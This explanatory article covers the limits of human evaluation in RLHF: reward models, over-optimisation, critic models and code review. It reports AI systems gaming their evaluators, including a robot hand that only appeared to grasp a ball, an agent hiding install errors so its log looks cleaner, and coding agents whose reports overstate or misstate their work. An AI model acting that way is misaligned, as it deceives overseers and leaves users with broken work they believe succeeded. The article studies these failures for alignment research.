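# The limits of human evaluation on tasks people cannot judge well

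## How human judgement becomes a training signal

Human evaluation of AI means asking people to judge what an AI system produces. Developers use these judgements to rank systems and to train them. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, depend heavily on human evaluation. These models first learn to predict text, mostly from the internet, but prediction alone does not distinguish good answers from common ones. For some tasks, developers can write an automatic check, such as whether a chess program won its game. Nobody has a similar check for whether a summary is faithful or advice is sound, so developers rely on human judgement for those tasks.

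This works as long as the raters (paid annotators, experts or ordinary users) can tell good work from work that only looks good. Sometimes they can't. The work may be too long to read carefully or too specialised for them, and a model trained on human ratings may have become good at getting high ones.

The main training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) gave it its present form, on Atari games and simulated robots. By 2023, RLHF was a key part of training GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023), a survey of the method's weaknesses.

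### From comparisons to a reward

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI wanted a model that summarises Reddit posts. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), they hired people to read a post with two candidate summaries and pick the better one, and published 64,832 such comparisons.

Training a model takes far more judgements than anyone can buy, so a second neural network, the reward model, learns to imitate the raters. It takes a post and a summary and returns a single number, r. The usual way to fit it is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers output A to output B:

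P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being preferred, a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance, and a lead of two gives it 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points estimates the chance that one beats the other. Fitting means adjusting the reward model until it assigns the highest possible probability to the choices raters made.

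A comparison records which output won, but not by how much. Casper and colleagues give an example of how this can mislead a reward model. Suppose that outputs of type A are always worth 1 to a rater. Outputs of type B are worth 10, but the rater notices this only 40% of the time and otherwise scores them at 0. Even with these misses, the rater's scores for B average 4, but A wins 60% of the comparisons, so a reward model fitted to them will favour A.

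In the last step the language model writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtract a penalty from the score:

reward = r − β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model)

The penalty grows when the trained model produces something that the starting model would hardly ever have written. Averaged over the trained model's outputs, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the outputs varied, and it keeps them similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful. Casper and colleagues note that without the penalty, language models often end up producing nonsense that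 scores well.

Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate examples. But the team had picked a task that people can judge. They used only posts from forums that the general public can understand, and only those with reference summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

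### True quality, approval and training reward

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that everyday talk of "what people prefer" treats as one. True quality, R*, is how good an output really is, for example whether an answer is correct. Establishing it usually takes several experts with no time limit, which is too expensive for training at scale. Approval, R-human, is the verdict of a single rater with limited time and knowledge. The training reward, R-train, is a cheap automatic score that stands in for approval, usually the output of a reward model.

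Their programming task measured correctness, approval and the training reward separately. A program counted as correct if it passed all the unit tests for its problem, about 34 short automatic checks. Approval was a student programmer's verdict after up to ten minutes of review. For the training reward, the team imitated how such programmers test code and checked only whether a program passed the two simplest tests. This reward matched approval well, since its correlation with the human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one human and another. Approval was a mediocre guide to correctness, with a correlation of only 0.49.

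Human approval differs from true quality when raters make mistakes. The training reward differs from human approval when the reward model predicts raters' judgements poorly, because it was trained on too few comparisons or relies on something incidental such as length. The training reward therefore contains both the raters' errors and the reward model's own. A developer can detect the reward model's errors by checking its scores with the raters. The raters' errors are harder to find because trained models are usually evaluated by human approval too, and Casper and colleagues point out that failures in training and evaluation will then coincide.

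### Four reasons why a rater errs

A rater may be careless because they are tired, bored, or hurrying to earn a per-item fee. They may lack information because the screen shows only part of what determines whether the output is good, which researchers call partial observability. The task may be too difficult for the rater to work out the answer even with all the information. Or the output may mislead the rater, for example by sounding confident or by telling them what they want to hear (sycophancy).

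Random rating errors do less damage than systematic ones because they mostly average out. Christiano and colleagues included carelessness in their formula as a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran their experiments with both clean labels and noisy ones, 33.6% of which differed from the clean version. With noisy labels, the relation between the amount of data and the quality of the result kept its shape and became only slightly less regular. But if raters regularly prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one, more comparisons teach the reward model that preference more exactly.

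Casper and colleagues divide the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which better practice within RLHF could address, and fundamental ones, which only a method other than RLHF could overcome. Carelessness counts as tractable because developers can improve working conditions and quality checks, though Casper and colleagues call it a marginal case because people will always make some mistakes. Missing information counts as tractable because developers can show raters everything the model observed, though presenting it intelligibly may be hard.

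Three claims in the survey's fundamental category organise the subject of human evaluation:

- People cannot evaluate performance on difficult tasks well. Human intelligence has limits, and a method that takes human judgement as its standard cannot correct that standard where it fails.
- Models can mislead people, and so can game their evaluations. Training rewards approval, so whatever wins approval grows more common, including tricks. Better raters fall for fewer of them, but the training keeps searching for the ones that remain.
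- Feedback trades cost against quality. Long conversations take long to judge, for instance, so a fixed budget buys a few careful judgements of long ones or many judgements of short ones.

The survey uses "fundamental" in a weak sense, since it allows that better practice can ease many of these problems and describes the boundary as soft. The boundary is softest between missing information and difficulty. For example, a rater with three minutes to judge a long document has all the information but can use only a fraction of it. The claim about cost also seems different in kind from the other two, since it applies to any method that pays for human judgement, whether or not it involves a reward model.

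Cost also determines whose judgement a developer uses. Annotators are paid to evaluate, and getting good feedback from them is laborious. Stiennon and colleagues wrote detailed instructions, answered annotators' questions in a shared chat room, and checked throughout how often annotators and researchers agreed, because an earlier project had produced summaries that its annotators rated highly but its researchers thought fairly poor. User feedback consists of votes and thumbs up or down from people using a product. It costs the developer almost nothing, and Casper and colleagues expect companies to turn to it to save money, at the risk of biased or even deliberately poisoned data. Users know what they wanted from a question, while annotators have to guess, but users who ask because they don't know the answer are badly placed to check the reply.

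### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. They show how a small flaw in approval can grow under training.

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and raters approve 90% of those. Another 45% are plainly wrong, and raters approve 10% of them. The remaining 5% are wrong but persuasive, and raters approve 95% of them. If the reward model predicts approval perfectly, the training reward for each kind of answer equals its approval rate.

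In *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) derives the ideal result of penalised training. Each output's ideal probability is its starting probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. With β at 0.1, the correct answers get a weight of 0.50 × exp(9), or about 4,052. The plainly wrong ones get 0.45 × exp(1), about 1.2, and the persuasive ones get 0.05 × exp(9.5), about 668. After rescaling, the correct answers have a probability of 4,052/4,721, or 86%. A lower β means a weaker penalty and harder optimisation.

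| β | Correct | Plainly wrong | Persuasively wrong | Mean approval | KL from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 50% | 45% | 5% | 54% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 86% | under 0.1% | 14% | 91% | 0.6 |
| 0.02 | 45% | under 0.1% | 55% | 93% | 1.3 |
| 0.01 | 6% | under 0.1% | 94% | 95% | 2.6 |

Light training removes the plainly wrong answers and raises correctness from 50% to 86%, as its designers hope. Correctness peaks at about 88%, near β = 0.17, where mean approval reaches 90%, the approval rate for correct answers. Beyond that point, approval can rise only by replacing correct answers with persuasive wrong ones, so every further gain lowers correctness. Someone who watched only the approval column would see steady improvement down to the last row.

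The whole effect comes from a gap of five percentage points in approval. If raters had approved 85% of the persuasive wrong answers instead of 95%, correctness would climb towards 100% as β fell. Whether raters approve some kind of wrong answer more often than the right one matters much more than how rare it is at the start, because its weight relative to correct answers grows exponentially with 1/β, by a factor of 1.6 at β = 0.1 and 148 at β = 0.01.

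The raters treat each kind of answer exactly as they did before training, but they also seem to get worse because training has removed the errors they could catch. Their false positive rate, the share of all wrong answers that they accept, rises from 18.5% before training to 95% at β = 0.1.

### Measured over-optimisation

Real training shows a similar rise and fall. Researchers had often seen performance drop while the training reward kept climbing, but human labels were too expensive for them to measure the effect carefully. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs. The team trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised language models against the smaller models. Because the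 gold model could score any output at little expense, the team could track this simulated approval throughout optimisation.

They used reinforcement learning and also best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. The gold score rose, peaked and fell in both. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b for constants fitted to the data, the curves were:

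best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a describes the early gains, and b describes the losses that later exceed them. Under best-of-n, the score peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. The team chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they extended the data to n = 60,000.

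Larger reward models lost less to over-optimisation. More comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models barely beat chance. The KL penalty did not raise the gold score reached at a given distance. It had much the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. In the invented example, too, β only sets how far the model moves along a fixed path.

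They blame the downturn mainly on outputs drifting away from those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers without limit, and the language model will then write answers longer than any rater would want.

The models in these experiments belonged to the GPT-3 family and are now several generations old, but later work has found the same curve. Many developers have since adopted direct alignment methods, which train the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Correcting for length did not remove the decline in those experiments and may have made it worse.

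Remedies have partly worked. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) supports combining several reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues, cited by Aouad and colleagues, found that such ensembles reduce reward hacking (raising the score without doing the task better) but do not eliminate it. For direct methods, *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) describes reweighting the training examples, which avoided the decline under a weak penalty, mostly by keeping the model close to its starting point.

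It was unclear how much more data helps until Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the square root of the logarithm by about 40%. A plain logarithm fits about equally well for their smallest reward model, but the data clearly rule out growth in proportion to the number of comparisons.

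Most of this research concerns the gap between training reward and approval, which is the more manageable of the two. Wen and colleagues observe that when a model exploits only its reward model, people can still recognise and reject the bad outputs. Developers also routinely collect fresh comparisons as the model changes. Fresh comparisons would not help in the invented example, because the reward model already matches the raters perfectly. A gold model cannot reveal that kind of failure, since the experiment treats its scores as the truth. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work, because real labellers sometimes choose what only appears to match their intent. Labellers did this with a simulated robot hand that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

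## The robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball

A simulated robot was supposed to grasp objects while human evaluators judged it through a camera. It learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. This is the earliest well-known case of RLHF rewarding the appearance of success. The example comes from OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which covers it in a few lines and a short animation. The paper by Christiano and colleagues on the same research has no grasping task.

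The post doesn't describe how raters judged this robot. For the other simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds, and the contractors took three to five seconds to pick the better one. The researchers instructed them to decide only on events they saw in the clip.

Comparisons of this kind could reward the trick because a single camera gives a flat picture, in which a hand on the object looks much like a hand in front of it. Early in training the hand moves more or less at random and sometimes passes in front of the object. A rater who compares such a clip with one where the hand is nowhere near the object will sensibly prefer the first. The reward model then learns to give high scores to a hand that covers the object on screen, and reinforcement learning makes that position more common. A real grasp takes a precise series of movements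 but looks hardly any better from the camera, so it earns little extra reward. A longer clip, in which the hand had to lift the object, would probably have exposed the problem.

None of this requires an intention to deceive. The same training would have exploited a faulty distance sensor in the same way.

OpenAI fixed the problem without changing the training method, by adding thick white lines to the scene to help raters estimate depth. The post gives no measurements of how well this worked. Collecting more comparisons of the original video would have repeated the mistake. In the Atari game Pong, however, raters could see what was going wrong. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless volleys. Collecting new comparisons during training was enough to correct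 this.

The same paper contains a less famous example of something raters can't see. The standard versions of its robot tasks penalise large torques, the turning forces at the joints. Raters can't see torques on video, so the team removed the penalty. That was reasonable for a benchmark, but large torques would still wear out a real robot's joints.

### How beliefs about the unseen enter the reward

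In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) generalized this kind of failure into a theory of partial observability. The usual theory of RLHF assumes that a rater sees the whole trajectory, s, which is everything that happened while the agent worked. It also assumes that the rater chooses between two trajectories according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with the total true reward of each, G(s), as its score.

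In the new theory the rater sees only an observation, o, such as a log file. Several trajectories may produce the same log, and the rater has a belief, B(s | o), about how likely each of them is. The score of the log is the average reward over those possibilities:

score(o) = sum over all s of B(s | o) × G(s)

Ordinary RLHF ignores this step and treats the score of the log as the reward for what really happened. Lang and colleagues call the result G_obs. It corresponds to approval, while G corresponds to true quality. With unlimited comparisons, training favours the policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) with the highest average G_obs, even if another policy has a higher average G.

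The raters in this theory know what they want and calculate averages without error. Real raters don't reliably do either, so Lang and colleagues call this assumption optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad.

They define two failures by comparing the policy that training selects with the truly best one. A rater overestimates a trajectory when G_obs is higher than G and underestimates it when G_obs is lower.

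- **Deceptive inflation** means that the selected policy gets a higher rating than the best one and that raters overestimate it more on average.
- **Overjustification** means that raters underestimate the selected policy less than the best one, but its true reward is lower. The agent gives up something of value to make a better impression.

They illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who meets an advisor for an hour each week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the hour to discuss next steps, but instead spends the full hour going through that work in detail. This leaves the advisor better informed but wastes most of the meeting.

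Lang and colleagues adopt a definition of deception in which a system systematically produces false beliefs while pursuing something other than the truth. The system doesn't have to intend to mislead anyone, so the robot hand qualifies as deceptive.

### A script that discards its error messages

In their main example, an agent installs graphics drivers on a computer and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics cards. The rater reads only the log. Adding "2>/dev/null" to the installation command discards any error messages, so a failed installation doesn't appear in the log. A successful one appears with or without that addition.

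Installing the drivers and stopping is worth 1 point in total. Drivers plus a working CUDA are worth 11. A failed CUDA installation brings the total to −4 if the log shows the failure and to −5 if it doesn't, because the rater dislikes concealed failures. (The size of this extra penalty is adjustable, and Lang and colleagues set it to 1 in their main experiments.)

Suppose the log mentions only the drivers. The agent may have stopped there, which is worth 1, or it may have tried CUDA, failed and discarded the error, which is worth −5. If the rater thinks these equally likely, the log gets a score of (1 − 5)/2 = −2. That is better than the −4 for an honest record of failure.

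The table shows how this affects the three sensible policies. "Suspicion" is the probability the rater assigns to a concealed failure when only the drivers appear in the log.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True value, CUDA works 50% of the time | Rating at 50% suspicion | Rating at 90% suspicion | True value, CUDA works 10% of the time | Rating at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
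| stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 | 1 | −4.4 |
| tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| tries CUDA and discards errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When CUDA works half the time, the best policy is to try it and log any errors. But at 50% suspicion, raters score discarding errors higher, 4.5 against 3.5, so RLHF selects that policy. This is deceptive inflation, and raters overestimate the policy by 1.5 points on average. RLHF selects honest logging only if suspicion exceeds 5/6, or about 83%.

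Very suspicious raters cause a different problem when CUDA works only 10% of the time. The agent should stop after installing the drivers, but a log that mentions only the drivers looks like a cover-up to these raters. The agent gets higher ratings by trying a CUDA installation that will probably fail and recording the failure. This is overjustification, and it lowers the true value from 1 to −2.5. Making the raters less suspicious doesn't help, because the agent then goes back to discarding errors. When CUDA works sometimes, but less than a third of the time, no level of suspicion leads ordinary RLHF to the right policy.

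In a second example, a program's installer logs only errors by default, so a successful installation is silent. Raters want the agent to install the program quietly, but neither trusting nor distrustful raters teach it to do this. Trusting raters read silence as success, so the agent learns to skip the installation, while distrustful raters teach it to produce a long log that they would rather not read.

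### What the theorem covers

A short calculation shows why any failure of this kind must involve deceptive inflation or overjustification. Write J for a policy's average true reward and J_obs for its average rating. Then for every policy:

J_obs − J = average overestimation − average underestimation

Suppose training selects a policy with a higher J_obs but a lower J than the truly best policy. The difference J_obs − J is then larger for the selected policy, so raters must overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. Greater overestimation together with a higher rating is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together with a lower true reward is called overjustification.

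The theorem assumes that a given trajectory always produces the same observation, that raters choose by expected reward under their beliefs, and that the learner wrongly assumes the raters have seen everything. It also assumes unlimited comparisons and a training process that finds the highest-rated policy. RLHF can still succeed when raters can't see everything. In the table, training selects the right policy when CUDA works half the time and suspicion is at 90%. The result also applies to direct alignment methods, since they learn from the same comparisons.

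### When the true reward is recoverable

If raters see everything, unlimited comparisons determine the total reward of every trajectory up to a constant, and the constant doesn't affect which policy is best. If raters see only part of a trajectory, the learner can still sometimes recover the true reward, provided it has an accurate model of what they believe about the rest. It can then search for a reward function that would have led people with those beliefs to make the choices they made.

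Several reward functions may fit the rater's comparisons. Lang and colleagues prove that, apart from adding a constant, only one kind of change is undetectable from the comparisons. Such a change comes from altering the rewards of individual states, and it averages to zero under the rater's beliefs for every possible observation. They call the set of these changes the ambiguity. If it contains only the zero change, the comparisons determine the true reward up to a constant.

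The silent installer example has no ambiguity, so a learner that knows the raters' beliefs can recover what they want. The CUDA example is ambiguous because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the command would have discarded errors. Suppose raters who see this log think the two commands equally likely. If we add 20 points to the reward for success with the error-discarding command and subtract 20 from the reward for success with the ordinary one, the average reward for the log is still 11. Every comparison comes out as before, but the best policy under the altered rewards is to discard errors. More comparisons of the same logs can't rule out the altered rewards, because the proof already allows for infinitely many.

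Lang and colleagues tested the correction with a simulated rater in four versions of the two examples. Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four, and the corrected method found it in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the theory predicted ambiguity there as well. The problems had only a handful of states, and the learner received the rater's exact beliefs. Small errors in the assumed beliefs have little effect when there is no ambiguity, but nobody has a practical way to specify what a person believes about everything a log might leave out, and people don't hold beliefs in that much detail.

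Changing what raters see, as OpenAI did with the white lines, seems more practical. Lang and colleagues also suggest paying for full observation of some of the work, or letting raters question the model about what it has observed. Questioning the model depends on getting truthful answers, which they describe as an unsolved problem.

### Judging an agent by its own report

The theory deliberately assumes that observations depend only on the state of the world, but a language model can also tell the rater how its work went. Lang and colleagues imagine an AI system that manages someone's money and assures them that the money is growing when it isn't.

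Software developers now face a similar problem with coding agents, which edit files and run commands over long sessions. Developers rarely follow each step, so the agent's report is often their main source of information. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asked an agent to repair a database that was failing because tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and reported, "This ensures tables exist before the checkpoint and shadow indexers try to query them." The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its code only after the user objected, and found that the code discarded every database command because each block of commands began with a comment. The agent had changed the code, but the user could not have learned from the report that the change had no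 effect.

Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of 435 reports sampled from real sessions. They count a claim as unfaithful if the agent's records contradict it or if it goes further than they support, so some of these claims may still be true. In a separate set of claims that agents withdrew or corrected after users challenged them, 69% overstated the success of the task.

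There is also evidence that coding agents overstate their work. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, found nine final reports that contradicted the record, and in all nine the agent claimed to have finished. None of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the record. These figures don't establish that training on human ratings caused the overstatement, but anyone who rated such work from the report alone would reward it.

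Reports also leave things out. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked language models 4,799 questions about what had happened during 37 coding tasks, such as which attempts had failed and what risks remained. The models answered 92.7% correctly when they had the full record, but only 52.0% when they had just the user's instructions and the agent's reports. Reading everything displayed in the terminal raised the score to 73.6%, but it meant reading about four times as much text. In one task, the agent had noticed that changing a password could, with certain account set-ups, cause a server error on the user's other devices, but its reports didn't convey this. Because the readers were language models, the results may not carry over to people.

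## Errors that reviewers missed in summaries and code

Raters also miss errors when they have all the information they need. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) measured this with summaries, which raters could compare with the full original text. The team also tested whether a language model could help by writing critiques, short comments that each point out a flaw. This is a simple form of scalable oversight, a set of methods meant to let people supervise systems whose work they could not judge unaided.

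### Planted flaws in summaries

The raters judged summaries that each covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. One summary described a medieval kingdom but left out that its king is a character from the video game Minecraft, which the story reveals in its last words.

The texts in the main experiment were roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words long. The summaries came from the model, from people who did the task honestly, and from people asked to hide a serious flaw, such as a claim that contradicted an obscure part of the text. Those who hid a flaw also recorded it, so the team could check whether a rater had found it.

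Raters with no time limit listed every flaw they could find, and they found the planted flaw 27% of the time. Raters who also saw eight model-written critiques found it 45% of the time. Both figures have a standard error of 5 percentage points.

Raters given a list of suggestions might have accepted false ones, so the writers of the misleading summaries judged the flaws that raters reported. The writers considered 73% of the flaws valid without suggestions and 71% with them, while the number of valid flaws per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96.

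With help, raters reported a flaw in 78% of the model's own summaries, up from 54% without it, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Training on the unaided ratings would have rewarded some flawed summaries as if they were perfect. However, most of the additional flaws were minor, and Saunders and colleagues describe some as nitpicking. Raters were also instructed to read only as much of the text as they needed, so they may have missed some flaws because they had not read enough, rather than because the flaws were hard to spot.

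The benefit of critiques was less clear for comparisons, which RLHF usually relies on. Early in the project, the team gave critiques to raters choosing the better of two answers, and measured their accuracy against the combined judgement of five unaided raters. Critiques written by people made the choices significantly more accurate, but the gains from model-written critiques were too small to distinguish from noise. Under this standard, a mistake shared by most of the five raters counts as correct.

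### Flaws that a model recognises but doesn't state

A critic can only help with flaws that it puts into words. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared a model's ability to write good answers, to recognise flawed ones, and to state what is wrong with them. They measured all three by the quality of the resulting answers:

- **Generation:** the model writes one answer.
- **Recognition:** the model writes two answers, and its own estimate of whether each contains a flaw decides between them.
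- **Critique:** the model writes two answers and a critique of each. A person judges whether the critiques are valid and how serious the flaws are, and this decides between the answers.

If a model picks better answers by recognition than by critique, it has information about quality that its critiques don't convey. This was the case for summaries, and the gap was about as large for the biggest models as for smaller ones. Among artificial tasks, recognition also did better on a type of logic puzzle, but critique did better on adding six-digit numbers and on reading comprehension. Critique may have done better on those tasks because something outside the model checked whether each critique was right, so a lucky guess at a flaw counted as much as a confident one.

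Raters who depend on a model's critiques won't learn about flaws that the model can detect but leaves out of them, so they will keep approving answers with those flaws. If a model can write good answers but can't explain what is wrong with worse ones, raters have no reason to prefer the good answers, and training may favour answers that only look good.

Some of the gap may be harmless. People can tell a cat from a dog without knowing how to explain it, and a model might recognise a careless writer's style without finding a specific mistake. Critiques can also go beyond what raters know. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common security flaw that nobody has discovered. Human labels of secure and insecure code would not teach a model to avoid it, but a critic might point it out, and a person could then confirm it.

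### Insecure code and confident programmers

Programmers who use an AI assistant also have to judge its work. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 participants, mostly university students, five short programming tasks with security risks. They gave 33 participants, chosen at random, access to an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. All 47 could search the internet and run their programs.

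| Task | Secure answers with assistant | Secure answers without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message digitally | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only if they are in one folder | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas, in the language C | 21% | 14% |

In the folder task, the program had to refuse any file outside "/safedir". One participant asked the assistant for this and accepted code that checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir". The check works for ordinary files, but it also allows files in a folder called "/safedir2" and links inside "/safedir" that lead somewhere else.

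On all five tasks, participants with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than participants without it did. Among those whose encryption was insecure, people with the assistant rated the security of their work 3.5 on average, compared with 2.0 for people without it. In the folder task, assistant users with insecure answers rated their trust in the assistant 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for those with secure answers. Trust may have led people to check less, or people who knew more about security may have trusted the assistant less and written safer code.

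Many participants tested only whether their programs worked. One received a message-signing program that was correct but insecure, wrote tests for correctness, and submitted the program once it passed. Another said, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now." Ordinary tests can miss security flaws because they use the inputs a programmer expects, and many flaws appear only with inputs an attacker would choose.

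The evidence that the assistant made code less secure is weaker than it appears in the table. The group without it had only 14 people, so each person accounts for 7 percentage points. When Perry and colleagues pooled the tasks and adjusted for participants' backgrounds, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). In C, where some participants also solved an easier version of the task, the results were mixed. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites another experiment in C, by Sandoval and colleagues, in which an assistant led to only 10% more security bugs. Codex is now several generations old, so these error rates are weak evidence about current assistants.

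### A critic trained to find bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model OpenAI later trained to critique code. When ChatGPT attempted the same folder task, its code also checked only the beginning of the address, and CriticGPT pointed out the error.

To train CriticGPT, the team paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts, although the team didn't strictly enforce this rule. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered program, and the team trained CriticGPT on these rankings with RLHF.

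Planting bugs in the code gave contractors something definite to look for in a critique. On unaltered code, they often disagreed about which critique was better, and critics trained only on those judgements performed much worse.

For comparison, the team asked contractors from the group whose ratings trained ChatGPT to review code. These contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python. They typically spent about 50 minutes on a program, while the student programmers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues had at most ten. Even so, both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than they did. Other contractors, who didn't know who had written each critique, preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time.

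McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews. Some contractors also didn't know the software libraries involved, and some bugs were very hard to spot. The comparison therefore partly measures the contractors' effort. McAleese and colleagues believe some people could outperform the models.

CriticGPT's lead was smaller on bugs that ChatGPT had introduced itself, where contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. An earlier rater had already noticed a problem in each of these programs, so the result doesn't measure how well CriticGPT finds errors that people overlook.

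Better evidence on overlooked errors comes from ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a first rater had called flawless. CriticGPT reviewed many of these answers, and contractors rechecked the ones where it reported a problem. In 24% of those cases, they found that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Second raters who worked without a critique gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of the flawless-rated answers they reviewed. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of reading a critique, because the 24% figure covers only answers where CriticGPT had reported a problem.

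### Catching more and inventing more

CriticGPT also reported problems that didn't exist. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more invented problems and nitpicks. To control this, they had CriticGPT produce 28 candidate critiques for each program and selected the one with the highest value of:

reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticised

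A higher λ favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also report more that don't exist. The best λ for training is unknown, because finding it would require collecting data and training separately for each value.

In one condition, contractors started with CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments and less often added them. The resulting reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and much more thorough than those of people working alone. They contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's reviews but more than those of people working alone.

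The critics did not help on harder programs. In one experiment, contractors saw two solutions to a difficult competition problem, one that passed all the tests and one that failed. They had 20 minutes to pick the right one and could not run the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference to their accuracy. The team had sampled ChatGPT many times to get a correct solution to each problem, and a single critique was usually not enough to find the bug in a wrong one. This negative result is especially important because the test suite measured the solutions' true quality independently of anyone's approval.

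### Code review in 2025 and 2026

Models have improved greatly since CriticGPT, but they still miss some bugs that require knowledge of a particular field. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments with five planted bugs each. Claude caught all five textbook errors every time, including a mistake in the leap-year rule. When the bugs required specialist knowledge, detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the bug. For a function that used the wrong method to interpolate a rate, the AI reviewer flagged an assumption about sorting, missed the real error and declared the code correct in all five attempts. Reviews by four models from three families showed a similar range of detection rates.

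Good results on planted bugs may not carry over to subtle natural ones. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an analysis of how much time AI saves once people count the time spent checking its work, cites work by Kumar and colleagues showing that planted defects can make detection look better than it is. The analysis was also meant to include a check against natural errors, but its material contained none.

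Companies have found model-written reviews useful but unreliable. *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025) reports that experts had mixed opinions of them and that some comments were irrelevant or completely wrong. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) found that developers at WirelessCar Sweden generally preferred receiving an AI review at the start to asking for help when they wanted it, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. This preference doesn't show that they caught more bugs.

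*Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025) concludes that models are too unreliable to review code on their own. It proposes that a model review every change and a person decide which ones also need human review. This saves effort, but if that person relies on the model's review, they have no reason to look further when the model misses a bug.

An AI review can also change where people look. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) had 29 professional developers review programs with and without an AI review, in more than 50 hours of recorded work. Those who had one accepted most of the issues it listed and focused on the code it flagged instead of searching the rest, so they may have been less likely to notice bugs elsewhere.

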